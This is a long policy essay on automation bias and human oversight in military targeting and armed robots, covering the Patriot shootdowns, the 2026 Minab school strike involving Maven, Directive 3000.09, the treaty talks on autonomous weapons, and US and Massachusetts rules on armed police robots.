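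In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked more directly at wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture themselves, cadets switched their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets responded more to whether the adviser was well tested than to whether it was a human or a machine.

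Training may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022, and the cadets were already much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores but cannot rule out other differences between the groups. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the trial counts suggest it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch.

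Even the cadets' low error rate may not apply to a reviewer whose only image of a building is years old, because that reviewer lacks the independent information that a clear picture of an aircraft gives a cadet. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss something the system never flagged.

Other recent results are mixed. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but they warn that this is a single study with clear limitations. Kahn and colleagues give an example of people distrusting a correct machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat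 system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* asked participants acting as forensic examiners to compare a suspect's picture with three candidates. The researchers randomly gave the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to see the candidate with the high score as the closest match. Police software that displays a score next to each face may therefore influence the human comparison that is supposed to check the software's results.

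Professionals at work seem less susceptible than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, with much weaker evidence for it where experts did a task like their real one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, found that risk-assessment tools had at most a very modest effect on judges, with no evidence of over-reliance. But judges usually have a file, a defendant and lawyers arguing both sides, and police supervisors may have much less information. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a concern raised at workshops that British supervisors might lack the resources to check AI reviews of body-camera footage.

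### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

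On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after Patriot radars produced a false missile track. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case of an attack, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired, so an order meant as preparation had the effect of an approval.

Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, partly caused by a practice of defaulting to automated settings. Real attacks were also rare, so false alarms could outnumber correct ones, as they can when facial recognition scans a crowd. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks.

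### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies heavily on anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Many outlets repeated this account, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

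Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The Iranian state broadcaster reported 168 dead in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). ARY News reported 168 students and 14 teachers dead in *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), perhaps because it mistook a total of 168 for the number of pupils. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed of these.

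#### The old record and the analyst's note

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military's target database still listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.

An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not linked to the main target database. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* calls this a note that the site was a school, but the article, like Bloomberg's, reports only that the analyst recorded changes. It is unclear whether the note used the word "school" or described new walls that should have prompted someone to look again.

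The Decoder reports that the target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, while its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But judging by the commercial images, pictures from about 2019 should have shown the new walls, so either the military's images were older than reported or reviewers missed what was in them.

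#### Who reviewed the target

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that once took hours.

The Pentagon had also cut the teams that try to reduce civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme began in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, headcount across several teams fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Commanders had also decided to leave the teams out of planning. One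 person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

More staff using the same database might still have missed the error. But these teams map where civilians live and work, so they could have supplied independent information. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether that information would have raised doubts about the school. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

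#### Whether AI had any part

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for a deadly strike on a school in Iran, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can compare images and search far more material than people can.

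By September, officials from the Pentagon's investigation were describing over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it was not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

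Both accounts could be right. People had left a wrong record in the database, and other people may have trusted software to catch it. This would be the second kind of automation bias, in which reviewers are reassured because no alarm has gone off. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The published accounts do not establish whether software or a person made that recommendation. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets that day, but this does not show that AI picked the school.

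After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks intelligence for signs that a target should be disqualified. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. This suggests software could have helped, but it does not prove the new function would have found the school.

#### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. A preliminary review in March found that the United States was probably responsible, and officials said in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report at least until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22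 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, said the causes were still not public. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version sets the deadline at 30 days after completion, so the Pentagon could delay the handover by keeping the investigation open.

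A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The finding is not binding and does not settle whether any individual is criminally liable. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

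### Would people alone make more mistakes?

Supporters of military AI reply that machines with human review may still make fewer errors than people alone. Albergotti compares these systems to self-driving cars, which he says can have horrific accidents while causing fewer deaths overall. The reply is reasonable, since people made serious errors at Minab and aboard the Vincennes. But car makers can count crashes per mile, while armies publish no comparable figures for strikes. Many mistaken strikes never become public, and the army that carried them out often controls the evidence.

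A fair test of human approval would use past targets that investigators have since confirmed as genuine or harmless, including some with outdated records. Researchers would randomly assign these targets to experienced staff alone, software alone, or experienced staff using the software. Both groups of staff would be the same size and have the same deadline. The researchers would count both the harmless sites each group approved and the genuine targets it rejected, because a group could avoid every wrongful strike by rejecting everything. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 2% and 1%, they would need about 2,300 targets in each group. No army seems to have published such a test.

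Even if software makes planners more accurate, it can increase the number of wrong targets they approve by increasing the total. Suppose planners working alone approve 100 targets a day and 3% are wrong, while planners with software approve 1,000 and 1% are wrong. The error rate falls by two-thirds, but the number of wrong targets rises from 3 a day to 10. Whether civilians are safer depends on whether the army uses the time it saves to check its targets or to strike more of them.

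## Rules for armed forces

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on people, whatever weapon they use. It has no separate set of rules for automated weapons. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main duties. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but both accept the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as customary law.

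### One shot from a border tower

Suppose the army with the machine gun on its border tower is at war with its neighbour, and the man walking towards the fence is holding something long.

Distinction means that soldiers may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. The man's long object could be a rifle or a shovel, and under the protocol, soldiers who are in doubt must treat him as a civilian. The protocol sets no percentage for doubt, so a score of 0.7 from the gun's software does not settle whether there is doubt. If he is a fighter but surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, nobody may shoot him.

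The rule of proportionality protects civilians near the target. Suppose a closer look shows that the man is wearing an enemy uniform, but a family is asleep in a tent behind him, in the line of fire. The commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Stopping a lone scout whom a patrol could catch would probably not justify firing towards the tent, but stopping the first man of an assault on the crossing might. Software can estimate where the bullets will land, but there is no common unit for comparing the family's lives with the defence of the crossing.

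Precautions are the practical steps taken before and during an attack. The people responsible must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a method and moment that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. What is feasible depends heavily on time. A man 600 metres away who walks at 1.5 metres per second needs almost seven minutes to reach the fence, so a soldier who shoots him in the first minute would have difficulty explaining why they did not try the second camera first.

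The commander has to make these judgements before switching the gun to automatic mode. A commander could conceivably do that for a few hours in a fenced strip that civilians have left, but it is very hard to see how one could do it for a footpath that farmers use.

### Legal reviews before use

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. The Pentagon has required similar reviews since 1974, although the United States is not a party to the protocol. No outside body checks the results, states need not publish them, and only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a standing review procedure.

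Article 36 suits a rifle better than a sentry gun with software. A rifle will behave the same way ten years after lawyers review it, but a supplier can change overnight what the gun's software classifies as a threat. To show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly marks fewer than one harmless person in 1,000 as armed, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. If the supplier then retrains the software, those results apply only to the old version. Replaying recorded footage through the new version is quick and will catch some new errors, but it cannot test conditions that nobody has filmed.

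Armies need a rule for deciding which updates matter, and pressure to field weapons quickly affects how they apply it. On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

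Reusing test results is reasonable if the weapon is the same, and a base under drone attack understandably wants its defences soon. But somebody has to notice that an update is a material change before a new review can begin. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum also makes refusing a request more work than approving it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued the corrected copy in November.

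### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons adds its own rules to the legal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, states that US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, though many news reports have described the directive as a ban on them.

The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, but need not control it by hand. A commander who studies the ground at dusk and then leaves a sentry gun in automatic mode until dawn could therefore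 argue that they had already exercised the required judgment.

Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

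Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Whether a gun needs this review depends on which targets it can select and which modes its makers have built in.

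| Gun on a US base | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A soldier selects every target, and the gun has no automatic mode | No |
| A soldier selects every target, but the gun has an automatic mode that the army keeps switched off | Yes |
| The gun selects people, and a soldier can cancel | Yes |
| The gun selects incoming missiles or drones to defend a staffed base, and a soldier can cancel | No |
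| The gun selects people, and nobody supervises it | Yes |

The exemption for base defence makes sense because missiles are fast and shooting at one rarely endangers a person directly, though Patriot batteries did hit friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive excludes some things altogether, including mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon.

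Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security also points to a gap in the rule that a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only a "specific target group" that an operator selected. If a swarm of drones sets out to attack a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives, the rule doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

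#### The 2026 update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and also requires a yearly review. The deadline passed on 3 September. A revised directive does not seem to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without announcing it.

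A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, asked Hegseth how an update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an adversary could trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons, hoping that host countries would restrict US bases. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiment and had earlier worked on the directive at the Pentagon, is less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusts the military to put reliability first but would like Congress to write the human role into law.

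A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This seems inconsistent with the directive itself, which sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, but it may be true of the weapons the US military uses today. Just Security knew of no report that the military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

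### What Congress has done

So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report. Under the defence act for 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires notice of waivers. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, each notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, and may include a classified annex. The committees can learn of a waiver up to a month after the Pentagon grants it, and the public may never learn of it.

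In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would turn parts of the directive into law. Commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The bill would bar the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor or profile individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would also create a central record of incidents.

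NOTUS notes that the bill does not define human judgement. Its ban on killing without "appropriate" judgement is therefore about as flexible as the directive. The bill's main advantage is permanence, because a president can order a new directive in 90 days but cannot repeal a statute.

The House committee's bill has a section on updating the policy for autonomous weapons but no stronger rules on human oversight, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for such rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin, whose AI Guardrails Act supplied some of the Senate bill's language, voted against the whole bill in committee (Slotkin, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before any of these provisions can become law. According to Greenberg Traurig, it was still undecided in October which of the Senate's provisions would survive.

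The Pentagon is building its Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. A memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memorandum, if lawmakers do not grant the new powers in time, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

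### Britain's policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British defence ministry's 2022 policy, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government has also said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, whereas American officials keep that option open.

The two policies are closer than this suggests. Britain reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons without suitable human involvement, while the Pentagon's "autonomous" also covers weapons that a person supervises. The same supervised sentry gun could therefore count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not as fully autonomous under Britain's. The terms "context-appropriate" and "appropriate" also don't specify how long a commander may let the gun run unattended.

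A British directive of 2024, *JSP 936*, covers more than the American one. It applies to AI throughout the armed forces, including software that only advises people, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. The American directive applies only to weapons, but it is more specific about who must approve them.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group took over the talks in 2017. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. At the convention's 2021 review conference, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons failed to get negotiations started.

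By late 2026 the experts had reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews, but not on whether it should be binding. The group's Dutch chair had circulated drafts of these elements in 2025, though the wording may have changed since. The drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. States would not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with existing law. For other lethal autonomous weapons, the drafts called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, which states could achieve by limiting the types of target and the time and area in which a weapon operates, and by training its users. The drafts also covered legal reviews and accountability.

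Much of this restates law that already binds commanders. The limits on time and area would add the most, because they would turn the general duty to take precautions into settings an inspector could check on a sentry gun.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority. It shows broad support but does not oblige any state to negotiate.

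#### The November conference

The convention's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended early on the 21st. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

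Delegates settled on a weaker mandate. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce a text rather than only keep talking, but any government that objected in November can object again in 2028.

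#### Who wants what, and why

The states that want a treaty argue that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, and that machines should not kill without human control or accountability. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine either supported or was open to a protocol, though its pilots rely on drones that guide themselves at the end of their flight. This suggests that an army can want both these weapons and rules for them.

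The United States prefers non-binding rules. Its delegation argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law already requires and encourage responsible conduct, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A 2018 US paper also argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and kill fewer civilians. American officials have also said the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2023, the United States promoted a political declaration on military AI as an alternative to a treaty, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024.

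According to Stern, Russia does not want to limit its options in advance, and Russian diplomats have long argued that existing law is enough. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction in November. Israel's reasons for its position that month are harder to find. In earlier rounds, its diplomats argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that automation might help armies comply with it.

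According to Anews, the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict, and restrictions on the rest. It argues that autonomous weapons, unlike bullets, can be unpredictable, and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Under its proposal, a sentry gun could not fire at people in automatic mode, however well it performed in tests, but a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles. The 2025 drafts did not include the ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

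The main disagreement is over whether general duties are enough. A good commander can apply distinction and precautions to a sentry gun without a new treaty. But "feasible" and "excessive" are vague enough that a careless commander could defend almost any setting, and a fixed limit on hours or targets would make that harder. If accurate automated weapons do save civilians, a total ban on targeting people could lead to some deaths. Neither side has published battlefield data showing how often such weapons save civilians.

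Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would probably begin without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The mine ban did change the behaviour of many armies, but several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, have recently withdrawn from it because they feared an attack.

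### What the rules leave out

Software that only proposes targets mostly falls outside the special rules. The Pentagon's directive does not treat Maven as a weapon because it does not fire anything, and a missile that hits a target from Maven's list is at most semi-autonomous. The 2025 treaty drafts had a similar gap because they covered weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Under the general law, a commander still has the same duty to verify a target whether or not software proposed it. The strike at Minab would raise the same question about verification if no software had been involved.

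This gap will matter more if software takes over more of the planning. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and it suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but provides none. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Senate's bill would partly close the gap, because it also requires human judgement when AI is used to plan attacks.

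The other large omission is force outside armed conflict. If the two neighbours are at peace, the soldier on the tower may not shoot the man at the fence merely because he belongs to a foreign army. Human rights law generally allows lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so a smuggler with a heavy bag is not a lawful target even if he ignores every warning. Proportionality in war means weighing the harm to bystanders against the military advantage, while in peacetime it means weighing the harm to the man himself against the danger he poses. The Geneva convention covers armed conflict, so a protocol under it would not govern a police robot or a peacetime border gun. The Pentagon's directive does not bind the Department of Homeland Security or a city police force.

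## Rules for police, schools and private owners that arm robots

The stricter peacetime limits on force also apply to the police. A police officer is usually trying to bring a suspect before a court, rather than defeat an enemy as an army does, and the suspect keeps the right to a trial and to the state's protection. The limits still apply when the officer uses a robot, but the robot changes some of the facts, especially how much danger the officer is in.

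### When police may use force

The main international text is the UN *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Officers must try non-violent means first. They may fire at a person only if lesser means would fail, and only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury or in a few related situations, such as the escape of someone who poses that kind of danger. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles are not a treaty, but human rights courts often use them to interpret treaties.

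US constitutional law is more permissive. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot 15-year-old Edward Garner as the boy climbed a fence after a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others.

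*Graham v. Connor* (1989) applies to all force police use during a stop or arrest, from handcuffs to gunfire. An officer became suspicious when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. Police injured Graham while they held him. The court said judges should ask, without hindsight, whether a reasonable officer on the scene could have acted that way. They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he resisted or fled.

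Lower courts generally don't require officers to choose the least harmful reasonable option. An American officer who could safely have waited may therefore comply with the Constitution and still breach the UN principles. States can set stricter rules. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when necessary to defend human life.

### When the officer is somewhere else

An officer facing a man with a knife may fire to save their own life, but an officer steering a robot from a van two streets away can't claim self-defence because, as Governing points out, a robot doesn't have to fear for its life. A man who attacks the robot is damaging property, which does not justify killing him. To justify lethal force, he must endanger somebody else, such as a hostage, a neighbour he could shoot, or the officers who will have to go in if the robot fails. The danger to those officers is the hardest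 to assess, because police can often avoid it by waiting.

Operating a robot remotely also weakens the case for giving officers the benefit of the doubt. Under *Graham*, courts defer to officers partly because they often have to decide in a split second, but a robot's pilot may have an hour. The pilot may also see less than someone in the room, and it is unsettled how judges should apply a test about an officer "on the scene" to a remote pilot.

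In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that considered only the moment of threat, so judges can also ask why police armed a robot and sent it in. The Court did not decide whether an officer's part in creating the danger counts against that officer. The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. In *McCann* (1995), it accepted that British soldiers in Gibraltar had honestly believed three IRA members were about to detonate a bomb, but found that the authorities had violated the right to life by the way they planned and controlled the operation. That approach suits robots because police make most of the important decisions before the robot reaches anyone.

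### Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers during a protest in Dallas, Texas, and then barricaded himself in a college building. Police negotiated with him for about two hours, but he kept shooting and told them he had planted bombs. Officers put about a pound of plastic explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the explosive. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes Dallas police as the first to kill a suspect with a robot. People controlled the robot remotely and made every decision.

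The killing probably passes the test in *Garner*, because Johnson was armed, had killed five people and was threatening to kill more. It is less certain that the killing was strictly unavoidable. The police chief, David Brown, said every other option would have exposed officers to grave danger, but Johnson was cornered, and critics asked why police did not wait longer or use gas. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018. No court seems to have ruled on whether using the robot was lawful, so the case is a weak precedent for either side.

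### California's public votes

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get approval from elected officials before they buy or use listed "military equipment". The list includes remotely controlled ground vehicles and drones, armed or not. A police department must publish a written policy for the equipment at least 30 days before a public hearing. The city council can approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy protects civil rights. The department then reports each year on the equipment's use and cost and on any complaints, and the council decides whether to renew its approval. AB 481 does not ban any equipment, so a council can approve armed robots.

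These votes brought two plans for armed robots into public view in 2022. In Oakland, police wanted to keep the option of loading live shotgun rounds into a robot's disrupter, a gun-like tube that normally fires water or a blank to disable a bomb. The robot could already fire live rounds, so Oakland would not have needed to buy a new weapon. The department dropped the idea after The Intercept reported on it that October.

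San Francisco's police department proposed using robots to kill when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other available option. On 29 November the city's supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, amended so that only a few senior officers could authorise such force. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might attach explosives. A week later, after public protests, the supervisors banned the use of robots for deadly force. EFF describes San Francisco as the first city to adopt such a ban, but objects that police can still use robots for less-lethal force.

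A council's vote limits police only if they keep to what it approved. Lipton and Hussain (2026) say in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the department's drone use has outpaced its written policy and evaded local and state oversight.

#### The 2024 veto

A 2024 California bill, AB 2681, would have made it illegal to make, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. It had no exception for police, according to Putman of Police1. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a briefing by the law firm Mintz.

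Newsom said he supported limits on armed robots, but argued that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal force to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open or to protect officers. POLICE Magazine noted that this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word. News reports describe such a use about five days earlier, when a sheriff's robot in Lubbock, Texas, released tear gas at an armed man in a motel and then pinned him to the ground. Newsom's example justifies an exception for sieges, but it doesn't justify exempting every private owner from a specific state ban.

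### The Massachusetts bill

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (H.5444, 2026) would ban armed robots, with some exceptions for police. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Representative Day told the House that drones and robots now dominate war zones. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, he also cited a Tennessee man caught preparing to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb and an Arizona teenager imprisoned for planning to bomb a pride parade with a drone.

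School drones that carry pepper gel, like those in Florida, show how the clauses would work together.

| Clause | Rule | Effect on a school drone with pepper gel |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Definitions | "Robotic device" includes drones. "Weapon" covers any device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury, including chemical irritants | The drone is a robotic device and the gel is a weapon |
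| (b) Ban | No person may knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate an armed robot. Offenders must serve at least 18 months | The supplier, its pilots and the school staff who keep the drones could face prosecution |
| (c) Threats and restraint | No person may knowingly use any robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them | Pinning an attacker down would be illegal even without the gel |
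| (d) Exemptions | The Pentagon, the state's National Guard and defence contractors for contracted work. The attorney general can grant waivers for some research, education and entertainment | A waiver "solely" for education would not fit a drone meant to stop a gunman |
| (e) Police | Police may use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger, and for related training | Even a police officer could not spray a person |
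| (f) Warrants | Police need a warrant to send an armed robot wherever an officer would need one | None, if a private company flies the drone |
| (g) Civil suits | Individuals can sue over violations for damages or a court order, and recover legal fees if they win | A pupil hit by the gel could sue |
| (h) Reports | Police report each use of an armed robot quarterly, and the state publishes the reports yearly | A private company would not have to report |

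A final clause, (i), tells the public safety secretary and the attorney general to write detailed regulations.

A supplier could try to comply with the bill by removing the gel from its drones and relying on ramming. The bill bans robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon", and a court would have to decide whether that covers a drone that is itself the weapon. A drone with only a camera and loudspeaker would probably be legal, so police could still use one to look into a classroom before they go in.

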